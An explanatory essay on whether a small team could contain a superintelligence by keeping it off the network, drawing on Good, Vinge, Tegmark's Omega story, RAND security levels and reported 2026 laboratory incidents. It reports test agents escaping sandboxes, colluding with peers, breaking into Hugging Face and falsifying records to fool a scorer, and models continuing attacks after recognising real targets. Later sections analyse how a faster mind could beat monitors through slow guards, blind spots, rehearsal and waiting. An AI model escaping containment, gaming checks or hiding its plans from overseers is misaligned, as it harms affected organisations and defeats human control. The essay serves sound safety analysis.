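# Could a Small, Careful Team Keep a Superintelligence Under Control by Keeping It Off the Network?

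## The question and the case for a no-network rule

Under a no-network rule, the builders of an AI system commit never to connect it to the internet or any outside computer. People who propose such a rule usually have a superintelligence in mind, meaning a system that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every kind of thinking. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines the word almost identically, as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks", and says that AI researchers now anticipate it. In outline, a few careful researchers (the team) build a superintelligence, run it on machines that touch no network, read what it produces and decide what to release. If the plan works, people get answers from a mind far better than their own without having to trust that mind. Whether it would work is an old question, but it became less hypothetical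 in 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing in supposed isolation reached the internet and broke into another company's systems.

The rule is meant to contain a system, which means keeping it from affecting the world except through outputs that its keepers choose to use. Security engineers call the physical arrangement an air gap. AKIT's *air gap (2)*, an entry in an Estonian security glossary, gives the standard definition: two systems have no physical connection, and data passes between them only manually, under human control. Some manual transfer is necessary because a superintelligence whose answers nobody read would be contained but useless.

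The plan has to cope with two kinds of rival. One is the contained system itself, if it works against its keepers. The other is a comparable system that other people have built and do not keep under such a rule. The team could contain its own system completely and still lose to the outside one.

### Good's condition and Drexler's proposal

*Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a 1951 remark in which Alan Turing imagined people keeping thinking machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments". Turing thought that we should feel greatly humbled even so.

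Later writers took up the question in the form the British mathematician I. J. Good gave it. His paper on the "ultraintelligent machine" appeared in 1965 and grew out of talks he gave in 1962 and 1963. He meant a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, which could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good favored building such a machine. His opening line, reproduced in the flyingpenguin blog post *Good 1964*, is that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine".

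Good's condition is odd because he expected the machine itself to provide the method of control, so people would need its cooperation before they had any way to enforce it. This leaves the question of what happens if the machine is not docile.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, had an answer to that. He proposed that people could constrain superhuman machines with rules or physical confinement, then examine their results and use them safely. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, reports the proposal in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. The reference list in the magazine version, *Technological Singularity* (1993), gives the source as Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Vinge described the proposal as Good's machine "with a dose of caution", but he held that a mind running a million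 times faster than its keepers would find a way out.

One of Drexler's two options is to build rules into the machine's mind that shape what it tries to do, which is still a kind of docility. The other is physical confinement, which doesn't depend on the machine's character. The no-network rule is a form of physical confinement. Much of its appeal comes from the fact that nobody yet knows how to verify the character of a mind that surpasses their own. Safety then depends on the barrier and the people who maintain it.

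Drexler later explored separating a system's capacity to learn from its knowledge of particular fields, in a technical report published by the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. Engineers would confine each problem-solver's abilities to one domain by controlling which specialised knowledge it receives and keeps. A team could combine this limit on knowledge with an air gap, which limits what the system can reach. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave qualified support to network isolation in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He wrote that if superintelligence were known to be only a decade away, developers should build a question-answering system with no internet access and constrained answers, rather than a general-purpose agent.

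### The Omega team

The fullest account of the plan in operation is a fictional story in *Life 3.0*, a book by MIT physicist Max Tegmark. Nautilus' *The Last Invention of Man* (2017), an excerpt from the book, presents the story at length.

The Omegas are a group inside a large technology company, handpicked by its chief executive for brilliance, ambition, idealism and commitment to helping humanity. Most of their colleagues think they are dreamers who are decades from their goal, an image the group has deliberately cultivated. The chief executive warns them that powerful governments, if they found out, would do almost anything, including kidnapping, to shut the project down or steal its code. The Omegas go ahead because they are convinced that if they do not do it first, "someone less idealistic" will. Tegmark attributes the same reasoning to many physicists on the Manhattan Project.

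Their system, Prometheus, runs in an access-controlled room with no internet connection. It learns from a local copy of much of the web, and its only output is messages and documents sent to a computer that the Omegas control. Because they have read Good, they have designed it to excel above all at programming AI systems. When they start it at nine on a Friday morning, it is slightly worse than they are at that task but vastly faster. By ten it has redesigned itself for the first time. The fifth version, at two in the afternoon, far exceeds their performance targets, and by nightfall they put it to work earning money.

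The way the Omegas earn their money shows what living under such a rule would involve. Prometheus writes small programs that do piecework on an online marketplace, and the Omegas run these on rented computers, each inside a simulated machine stripped of almost everything. In the transcription jobs, one audio file goes in and one text document comes out. The simulated machine is then erased and rebuilt, so that nothing inside it can learn from one job to the next. The piecework brings in about a million dollars a day. Computer games would bring in far more, but a security specialist on the team objects that games need full access to the player's machine and would give Prometheus a way out. The Omegas give up games, and most of the software market with them, and make films instead, because they can watch and understand a film. Within three months their media company takes in over $100 million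 a day.

From there the Omegas expand politically as well as commercially. They refuse to build robotic factories that Prometheus could control directly. Instead, they hire engineers around the world and give them Prometheus's research reports, pretending that colleagues at other sites wrote the reports. They acquire news channels, which they use at first to gain the public's trust and, about two years in, to persuade. Prometheus selects the candidates who will win elections. An alliance of companies that the Omegas secretly control gradually takes over the work of governments, and the story ends with a single power running the planet.

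Prometheus never escapes in the story, and nobody frees it. But the Omegas' rule is somewhat looser than a strict no-network rule, since programs that Prometheus wrote run on other people's computers from the first weekend. By the second year, Prometheus is finding news stories "via real-time monitoring of the Internet", and Tegmark does not explain how that information gets to a machine with no connection.

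### Three ways to lose control

In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), the researcher Kaj Sotala argued that escape is only one of the ways a plan to contain a superintelligence could fail. He was answering a common criticism that fears about AI depend on a long chain of events, each of which has to happen. He replied that several separate routes lead to dangerous outcomes and any one of them would be enough, so blocking one leaves the others open. He distinguished three such routes for a contained system.

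The first is breach, in which the system gets past its barriers against the team's will. It might exploit a weakness in the physical security or deceive a person into helping without knowing it. Sotala lists manipulation of the guards under escape in general, but it is clearer to draw the line at what the person knowingly does. Someone who unwittingly carries a hidden program out of the room is part of a breach, while someone the system persuades to plug in the network cable has made a choice, even if a bad one.

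People may decide to release the system by connecting it to the network or otherwise setting it free. Sotala gives four kinds of motive. Owners may want the profit that an autonomous system brings, or fear competitors who already have one. Some people may come to think that confining such a mind is wrong, or feel towards it as they would towards a child. Researchers may become confident, rightly or wrongly, that it is safe. A person who is dying, or on the losing side of a war, may prefer a small chance that the system will save them to near-certain death.

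In steering, the system stays contained, but people come to follow its advice without judging it, so it decides what happens. Sotala explains that people may lack the time, ability or confidence to check advice from a source with a long record of being right, and that an official who follows the recommendation has an excuse if things go badly. He cites robots that locate hidden snipers and point them out to soldiers. Once soldiers trust the robot enough to fire wherever it points, they are in a sense carrying out its orders, and giving the robot its own gun would only remove a formality. The Omegas may be in a similar position by the end of Tegmark's story, when they own everything but all the plans come from Prometheus. Tegmark doesn't say whether anyone on the team could still tell a good plan from a bad one.

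### The case in six premises

Nobody has to believe that an air gap is magic in order to favour the plan. A reasonable supporter would make six claims:

1. Isolation leaves the system little power to act.
2. The team can stop attempts to get out before one succeeds.
3. The team's members will keep the rule.
4. Competition will not make them drop it.
5. No outside rival can undo the result.
6. It is acceptable for the outcome to rest on these few people.

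These claims play different roles in the argument. The first two address breach, and each makes the other less critical, because a system with no power would not need stopping and a sufficiently alert team could tolerate a system with some. The third and fourth address release, which even the best barrier cannot prevent, since the people who control the barrier are the ones who would choose to release the system. The first claim also covers steering, provided that "power to act" includes whatever the system can bring about through people who use its answers. The fifth concerns machines that the team does not own. The sixth is a moral claim, and it could be false even if everything else went perfectly.

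Supporters of the first premise distinguish thinking from acting. A system without a network cannot copy itself to other computers, rent more of them, move money or write to anyone outside. More intelligence does not obviously help, because the system lacks a channel to the outside. Tegmark compares the walls of the Omegas' simulated machine to the laws of physics, in that the software inside could no more leave than a person could travel faster than light, however clever either might be.

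Even if the system still has some power, the team can turn it off and controls its hardware and schedule. The team can pause the system for a month while it studies a single answer, and it can erase the system's memory, as the Omegas did with their transcription programs. One clear attempt to escape would be reason enough to shut everything down, so the system would have to succeed before anyone noticed it trying. Sotala, who is not enthusiastic about confinement, allows that a careful design might combine some internal motivation to stay contained with external safeguards that monitor the system.

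The argument for trusting a small team is that its members can all be chosen for caution. A company with ten thousand employees cannot be that selective, but a project with a few dozen can turn away anyone who treats the danger lightly. The members know one another and know what is at stake. A small group also gives an outsider, or the system, fewer people to manipulate. Of the motives Sotala gives for releasing the system, careful recruitment seems best able to screen out misplaced confidence and sympathy for the machine.

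Competition puts pressure on the whole group, but the plan's defenders can draw on the Omega story, which suggests that a contained system might still be worth a great deal. The Omegas turned down markets worth hundreds of billions of dollars because of the risk, and won anyway. If written answers alone are valuable enough, the team can follow the rule and stay ahead. Secrecy is supposed to help too, since competitors don't race against a project they have never heard of.

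The fifth premise depends on timing. A project's lead is the time between when it reaches a given level of capability and when the next project does. With a long enough lead, the team could use its system's advice to prepare before an outside rival exists, for example by improving defences or persuading governments to forbid unrestricted systems. At the extreme, the team might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to overrule everyone else. The Omegas gain this advantage, and no outside rival appears in the story.

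This leaves the question of what right these people have to decide. The usual defence is that they are better than the likely alternatives, not that they have a mandate. Defenders argue that if somebody is going to build a superintelligence, somebody will hold the power that comes with it, and a few people chosen for their caution and idealism are a better bet than whoever would otherwise have built it first. The Omegas started for this reason.

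## What cutting the network prevents and what it leaves open

The first premise in the case for the plan, that isolation leaves a system little power to act, is about half right. Cutting the network connection is worth a good deal because it takes away several of the system's abilities. But the team builds the system for its answers, so those have to leave the room, and chips, data and people have to go in.

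### What isolation takes away

Copying is probably the most important ability to remove, because an off switch only works on machines that somebody can find. A team can switch off a system in its own building, but if copies were running on rented computers in a dozen countries, people would have to find each one first. Finding every copy takes time even inside a single company. After OpenAI's agents broke into another firm's systems in July 2026, the company shut down the whole family of experimental models behind most of the attack. Staff reported the shutdown complete by July 23, then found one more version, which they stopped on July 29.

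An isolated system could hardly smuggle itself out in its written answers either. A modern AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who holds the weights can run the model. The research organisation RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, put the weights of leading models in the terabytes. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes, or two million megabytes, and the team reads a hundred pages of output a day at 3,000 characters a page. That is 0.3 megabytes a day, so getting all the weights out would take about 18,000 years. Engineers can build a similar limit into hardware. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a physical cap on how fast data can leave the area that holds the weights, so that nobody can extract them even if every other protection fails.

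Isolation also limits the system to the chips the team installed. The system can affect the world only through a person, and only as fast as people read and decide.

Keeping the system off the network also protects against outsiders. RAND judged in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. A thief who got hold of the weights could run the same system without any restrictions, and the team would then have built the outside rival itself.

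### What still gets through

People still read the system's outputs, and what they read affects what they do. Vinge expected a confined mind to free itself through "helpful advice". This could work even if the advice were true and raised no suspicion, as long as the keepers had good reason to follow it and didn't foresee its further effects. Whether a system could persuade its keepers to break the rule outright is a separate question, and the answer depends on the keepers.

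People and goods still enter the building after the network is cut. In a later essay, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, lists ways to attack an AI developer, including bribery, extortion, planting a job candidate, tampering by suppliers, armed break-in and military takeover. None of these needs an internet connection, and the list has a separate entry for access to air-gapped networks. RAND recommends that developers monitor the whole supply chain, down to the air conditioners, well before they reach the highest level of security.

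The system needs outside data, which can carry hidden attacks. Thiergart and colleagues would hold all such data in a staging area until automated tools and human reviewers have screened it. They add that reliably detecting these attacks is still an unsolved research problem, and that the best existing methods fail against sophisticated opponents. Most of these dangers come from outsiders trying to break in, but a contained system trying to escape could benefit from the same weak points.

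Cutting the network also doesn't stop the system from giving people designs. The figure of 18,000 years applies to the weights, and knowledge of how to build a system is far more compact. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study of such knowledge (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), found that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to convey some of it. A superintelligence that understood its own construction might be able to put the main ideas for a successor into a few pages. If someone used those pages to build the successor on connected machines, the original's air gap would still be intact. People can build less exotic designs for the system too. The engineers whom the Omegas hired used Prometheus's ideas to build things that it could never have built itself.

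### Safety and usefulness pull apart

The system's answers are useful only if someone acts on them, and the system can then affect the world through the answers it chooses. The number of bits in an answer puts a crude ceiling on that choice, since *n* bits let the system pick among at most 2ⁿ messages. If the team accepts only a yes or a no, the system has two options, and ten such answers allow 1,024 combinations. English text carries very roughly one bit per character, so a page of 3,000 characters allows something like 2³⁰⁰⁰ messages, which for practical purposes is no limit.

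The ceiling doesn't show whether readers can tell a good answer from a bad one, which matters more. Suppose the team writes a mathematical statement, asks for a proof in a formal language, and runs the proof through a small checking program. Nobody reads the proof, so the team learns only whether the checker accepted it, which is one bit. The system can't get a false statement accepted unless the checker has a flaw. The system still has some influence. It could withhold a proof it is able to give, and a true theorem can have large consequences, for example if it reveals that a common form of encryption is weak. But the team chose the statement, so it can consider those consequences beforehand.

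Suppose the team asks how a government should respond to a neighbour's military build-up. No program can check the answer. Evidence about whether the advice was good arrives years later, and even then nobody can observe what other advice would have led to. The system decides which facts to mention and which options to compare, so it could greatly influence its readers without writing a false sentence. An air gap does nothing to prevent this kind of steering. The readers' only protection is their own judgement, and they asked because they expected the system's judgement to be better.

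Most of what people would want from a superintelligence falls between these cases. Engineers can test a new drug or computer chip, but tests mainly catch the faults someone thought to look for. The Omegas' preference for films over games reflected the same concern, although a film can also influence its viewers.

A team could ask only questions whose answers it can check. That would make the first premise look fairly good but weaken the fifth, that no outside rival can undo the result. The team planned to deal with outside rivals by using its system's advice to improve defences and persuade governments, and advice on persuading governments is very hard to check. The version of the plan that is safest against the contained system therefore gives the least help against outside rivals.

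In 2019, Russell recommended an isolated oracle, a system that only answers questions. This is one of the more cautious proposals, but he warned that an oracle would still have a reason to leave its controlled environment, because it could get more computing power outside and perhaps some control over what people ask it.

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, all then at FHI, had already examined oracles at length in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). They concluded that developers should always use physical isolation but never regard it as enough. They thought an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted system but would remain potentially dangerous. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested running several slightly different oracles and showing people an answer only when all of them agree. This should catch an error or a hidden agenda peculiar to one oracle.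 It would help less if they all shared the agenda, which seems quite possible if the same people trained them in much the same way.

### What full isolation would demand of a developer

RAND's report contains the best-known attempt to specify what strong isolation would involve. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and Level 4 should stop most standard operations by leading state-backed groups. Security Level 5 (SL5) should plausibly thwart most of the most capable states' top-priority operations. Thiergart and colleagues describe such an operation as comparable to a thousand people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

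At that level, the weights sit on a completely isolated network, except for any copies serving customers. Nobody gets unsupervised access. Guards routinely inspect devices, and staff may not plug in an outside device even to fix an urgent fault. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at Level 3, four at Level 4 and eight at Level 5. In 2024 it wrote that Level 5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

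The experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on cutting the number to the "low tens", while others thought this unnecessary, unjustified or unworkable. The plan's small team looks well suited to such a limit. Leading developers employ thousands of people, though, and it isn't clear that a few dozen could run both the project and the computing site, where somebody has to maintain the power supply, replace failed chips and guard the doors. The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group behind the standard, has about a hundred people on its technical side just to work out the requirements.

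Developers may want to train a model across several data centres, but Thiergart and colleagues would keep each store of weights in one building and have staff carry any large transfer to another site on encrypted physical media. They acknowledge that this may rule out training across distant sites, or force developers to do it very differently. Nevo estimated that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. In 2025 he wrote that no existing facility or security plan could allow full use of a leading AI system while defending it against the most capable states.

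Nobody seems to have measured how much work a laboratory would lose under such rules. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures they expected to hurt productivity, collaboration and culture. Researchers on an isolated network lose the ordinary web, outside software and any AI assistant that the developer hasn't installed on that network. Thiergart and colleagues would allow only code that has passed testing and is cryptographically signed near the weights.

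That last requirement is harder to meet now that AI writes so much of the code. According to Nevo, Google and Microsoft said in 2025 that AI wrote up to 30% of their code, and by late 2026 it was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories. On an isolated site, some of this code would run the monitoring and control what leaves the building. A few dozen people can't read code as fast as AI systems write it. They could slow the work to the pace at which they can read, or they could rely on other AI systems to read the code, but then part of the barrier would depend on the good behaviour of software much like the software it contains.

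Leading AI companies are well short of SL5. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* put their security in 2026 at roughly Level 3. It also describes a reported breach in April, in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. The SL5 standard was at version 0.1 in March 2026. By 2028 or 2029, the task force wants developers to be able to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to.

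Thiergart and colleagues mainly had in mind a laboratory close to fully automating AI research, a situation close to that of the Omegas. They mention the danger that a model might sabotage research or try to escape, and they think defences against spies would cover much of it. But their first version contains no measures aimed specifically at a model that works against its developer.

### How isolated networks have held in other fields

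Armed forces, intelligence agencies and nuclear plants have kept some networks off the internet for decades, and several failures are public. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant even though the control systems there had no internet connection. RAND notes that it used at least four software flaws unknown to defenders. In 2008, other malware got into classified US military networks. William Lynn, the deputy secretary of defense, disclosed this two years later and called it the most significant breach of US military computers up to then. Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden, who both had authorised access, each took large numbers of secret documents out of networks that the US government keeps separate from the internet.

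Cases like these can't give a reliable failure rate, because networks that hold don't make the news and governments have reasons to keep quiet about some that fail. Still, in each case a person or an object crossed the gap, and the attackers were either insiders or, as far as anyone can tell, states. Isolation seems to have made remote attacks so difficult that few others could manage one. A contained superintelligence would start behind the barrier, as an insider does, but it couldn't walk out.

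### The laboratory incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. It ran the models as agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own with computer tools. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a software environment meant to isolate it. Many agents could still use an internal service that supplied software packages, and OpenAI relied on that service and its network controls to keep them off the internet and apart from one another.

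These controls had failed before the main incident. By OpenAI's account, agents in training began leaving messages for one another through the service in May, and by May 26 some had reached the internet. An internal team noticed. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert about agents in a later test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On July 5, after the service had crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The responders took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses they had found. Testing resumed on July 7, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

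Between July 11 and 13, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they thought it might hold material about their test. They ran their own commands on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a foothold on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. The alert that led to OpenAI's discovery concerned activity in its own systems and came on July 19, eleven days after its agents had got out. OpenAI made the connection with Hugging Face on July 20 and says the incident didn't affect its customers' data.

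OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board, where they sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never joined the board. Of the 533 that had been on it for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. About 7% of the agents whose records the investigators examined had falsified some of those records in small ways, seemingly to fool the test's automated scorer rather than people.

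The investigators had six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI tools to read the records, though they say these tools were often unreliable, and they couldn't question the main model involved. Their counts are approximate, but their overall findings match OpenAI's account.

The news prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, a Claude model had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations in total. The earliest dated from April, about three months before anyone at Anthropic knew. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed either. In the worst case, a model got into a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left the models with internet access, although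 Anthropic had told them they had none, so they didn't have to defeat a barrier to get online.

In another case from April, testers instructed Claude Mythos Preview to try to escape a sandbox, and it got out, reached the internet and emailed a researcher, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026). The instruction makes the case less alarming than it sounds, because the escape is evidence that the model could get out but little evidence that it would try without being told to.

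### Bad configuration or knowing trespass

One interpretation of these events is that the people who set up the tests are to blame. Anthropic describes its cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, which seems fair for most of the runs. When a model has been told to break into a fictional company and assured that nothing around it is real, treating a real company as part of the exercise is partly excusable.

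OpenAI's set-up was at fault too. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to audit safety systems for nuclear plants, says that sandboxes are notoriously insecure and that this environment was never truly sealed because it was linked to a software service. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect such systems. OpenAI had also mistakenly given many agents impossible tasks, and it had trained the main model to be unusually persistent.

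On the other reading, the systems knew they were doing something wrong. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway because they wanted to help the group find a way to cheat the test and were generally inclined to help their peers. Anthropic's cases partly fit this reading too. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, but this never made it stop. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that its plan would be wrong if the internet were real, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model did stop once it concluded that its target was real, although Anthropic cautions that three unplanned incidents can't establish a trend.

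Both readings are true of the OpenAI case. The agents could get out because of bad configuration, and they kept going because of their own reasoning. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the people in charge believed that their systems were isolated when they were not, which may be more troubling for the no-network rule. Nobody at Anthropic discovered this for months, and testing at OpenAI continued even though some staff saw signs of it.

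### From sandboxes to a superintelligence

None of these incidents involved an air gap. A supporter of the plan can fairly say that they show what happens when developers use software walls with a service running through them, which the plan rejects. The break-ins at Hugging Face and at the organisations in Anthropic's cases also began in hacking tests, in which the models were told to attack something. But agents have tried to get past a barrier without such instructions. OpenAI reports that in May an agent completing a spreadsheet tried and failed to break through the software service to reach files it needed on the internet. The supporter can add that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack were far from superintelligent, since they were trying to fool a check that did not exist.

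Laboratories can learn from testing today's models that a given form of isolation is inadequate, but not that it would hold a superintelligence. If a weaker system gets past a barrier, it is reasonable to expect that a much stronger one could too if it tried. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing company Apollo Research, made this point to Booth when he asked what to expect of much more powerful models if developers can't contain the present ones. But a weaker system's failure to get past a barrier is little evidence that a much stronger one would also fail.

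A proper air gap would have blocked the route that OpenAI's agents took. But the agents would still have needed the software that the service provided to do useful work. On an isolated site, people would have to carry that software in and check it, and they would face the same temptation to speed up the process. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

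Some security specialists now want full air-gapping anyway. Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consulting firm Accenture, said that air-gapping "kind of isn't optional anymore", as quoted in CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*. Anthropic promised closer monitoring and stronger test environments but did not commit to air-gapping its tests completely. In its account of the incidents, it called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the risk of internet access against the realism it adds to a test.

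## Whether a faster mind wins by trying many strategies

The plan's second premise is that the team can stop attempts to escape before one succeeds. The usual objection is that a system thinking far faster than its guards can consider far more ways out than they can prepare for, and it needs only one that works.

### Vinge's prisoner

In Vinge's thought experiment, you are locked in your house and can reach your masters, who think a million times more slowly than you do, only through a limited data link. Vinge had little doubt that within a few years, your time, you could think of "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. A year for you is about 32 seconds for them, so if one of them takes ten minutes to read a message, you have about nineteen years to plan the next one.

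Besides the difference in speed, the conclusion requires that you want to leave, that some message would free you if your masters acted on it, and that they are willing to act. You also have to find that message mostly by thought, because a reply takes years to arrive, and your masters have to leave you running while they think.

The team can partly address that last condition by pausing the system while they study each answer. But the system still has to run for as long as the questions require, and at a million times human speed, one hour of computing is 114 years of thought.

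Speed also helps more with some escape routes than with others. A system attacking the software around it can try again as fast as its chips allow, but if it needs a person to do something, it has to wait for that person. A team that reads twenty messages each working day gives it about 5,000 chances a year, however fast it thinks.

A factor of a million may be too high. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anybody builds it with present methods, work out a lower figure in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. Even if a machine needed a thousand transistor operations in a row to do the work of one firing, it could think 10,000 times faster than a person.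 This is an estimate of what existing hardware physically permits, not a forecast for any particular system. But Vinge's argument hardly depends on the exact factor, because even at 10,000 times human speed, a machine left unattended for a sixty-hour weekend would have the equivalent of nearly seventy years to think.

Vinge didn't think speed was the main issue. He called a merely fast mind "weak superhumanity" and guessed that it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which at his ratio is tens of thousands of years of its own. "Strong superhumanity" would be a better kind of thinking. He asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach any human insight in a thousand years of dog life. Presumably it wouldn't, and a fast, confined mind could likewise spend millennia missing a way out because it lacked the concepts to see it. A superintelligence would have both advantages.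 Its speed would allow more attempts, and its better thinking would make each one more likely to work and harder to notice.

### Attempts, detection and delay

Some simple arithmetic shows how much the number of attempts matters. The figures are illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones.

Suppose that each attempt to escape succeeds with probability *p*, regardless of earlier attempts, and that nobody ever notices a failure. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a million, the chance of at least one success is about 63% after a million attempts and about 95% after three million. On these assumptions, a superintelligence that keeps trying will eventually escape, and a faster one will tend to escape sooner because it can make more attempts in the same time.

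But suppose the team catches each attempt with probability *d* and then shuts the system down for good. If an attempt leads to neither escape nor shutdown, the system tries again. This delays the outcome but doesn't change the odds, so the chance of eventual escape is *p*/(*p* + *d*). If *d* is one in a thousand and *p* is still one in a million, that chance is about 0.1%. The system makes about a thousand attempts on average before it escapes or is shut down. A faster system makes them in less time, but its chance of escape is the same.

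This is a strong reply to the speed argument. It works even with guards who miss 999 of every thousand attempts, but it requires them to act at once when they notice one. Suppose instead that the system makes *m* more attempts after the team notices and before the machine stops. The team wins only if it notices before any attempt has succeeded and all *m* further attempts fail, so the chance of escape is 1 − (*d*/(*p* + *d*)) × (1 − *p*)ᵐ.

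| Further attempts before shutdown | Delay at one attempt a second | Delay at a thousand a second | Chance of escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 10 seconds | 1.1% |
| 100,000 | 28 hours | 100 seconds | about 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 11.6 days | 17 minutes | 63% |

A faster mind therefore benefits from attempts that nobody notices and from guards who react slowly. If it makes a thousand attempts a second, a guard who notices one and goes to ask a colleague's opinion loses most of the benefit of having noticed it. An automatic cut-off would remove nearly all of this delay, but it would also stop useful work at every false alarm, and people tend to make alarms less sensitive when they go off too often.

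In practice, people have reacted slowly. OpenAI took eleven days to notice its agents' escape in July 2026. At one attempt a second, a single agent could make about 950,000 attempts in that time, and about 700 agents worked in parallel in the attack itself.

Detection doesn't always lead to a shutdown, as OpenAI's response to its June alert showed. In *Can we just pull the plug?*, Yudkowsky and Soares complain that when AI companies caught models planning to steal their own weights, they found reasons to dismiss each incident, such as claiming that the model was too incompetent to succeed or that the test was too contrived. In the formula, *d* is the chance that somebody notices and ends the contest, so a log entry that nobody acts on doesn't increase it.

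A shutdown also doesn't always last. If the team repairs the fault and restarts the system, a new contest begins. If the system has a 0.1% chance of winning each contest, its chance of winning at least one is nearly 10% over a hundred contests and about 50% over 700. OpenAI's agents were out again a day after testing resumed in July.

When shutdown is prompt and permanent, the chance of escape depends only on the ratio of *p* to *d*. If a better mind raised *p* to one in a thousand and cut *d* to one in a million, that chance would be 99.9%, and speed would again make no difference.

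### Attempts that are not independent

The formulas treat attempts as independent, each with the same chance of success, *p*. This is unrealistic and can make escape look either more or less likely than it is. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the barrier has no flaw the system could ever find. Then the chance of escape can't exceed 1%, however many attempts the system makes, because every attempt faces the same barrier. But if the system learns from its failures, *p* rises as it keeps trying.

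Detection can go wrong in the same way. The one-in-a-thousand figure might be an average of two cases, one where the monitor works and one where it has a blind spot. If there is a 1% chance that the system can find a blind spot and keep trying there undetected until it succeeds, its overall chance of success rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. Most of the risk then comes from the possibility of a blind spot, and adding guards would do little to reduce it if they all watched the same screens.

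A more serious difficulty is that the system can rehearse. Vinge's prisoner thinks through a million plans, discards those that would fail and tries the best one. Its masters see only that attempt, so the discarded plans don't put it at risk of being caught. Speed therefore works somewhat like quality, because thinking for longer raises the chance that the first visible attempt will succeed.

Keepers may also fail to recognize an escape attempt that they can see. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare checking a superintelligence's invention to checking a machine built by aliens who have a strong reason to trick you. Such an invention is an example of Vinge's helpful advice, and the comparison suggests that *d* would be lowest for the plans the system had prepared most carefully. An attempt to persuade a keeper can also pass for ordinary conversation.

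Rehearsing an escape helps the system more the more accurately it understands the defenses. The team can withhold plans of the building, details of the monitoring and information about its own members, and a plan built on a wrong guess fails when the system first tries it. OpenAI's agents, for example, put great effort into fooling a check that did not exist. The team may also be able to read some of the rehearsal, since present models often reason in text and investigators have learned a good deal from it. But people couldn't read centuries of reasoning produced in an afternoon. They would need other AI systems to read it for them and would have to hope that the text accurately recorded the system's reasoning.

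### A system that waits

A confined AI that understood its odds would wait for a good chance to escape rather than make a thousand attempts at one in a million. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this of any AI smarter than people. They think it would have a strong incentive to "bide its time" and hide its plans until nobody could respond. The team would then have no attempts to detect, so even excellent monitoring would produce the same empty log as it would for a system that had no wish to leave.

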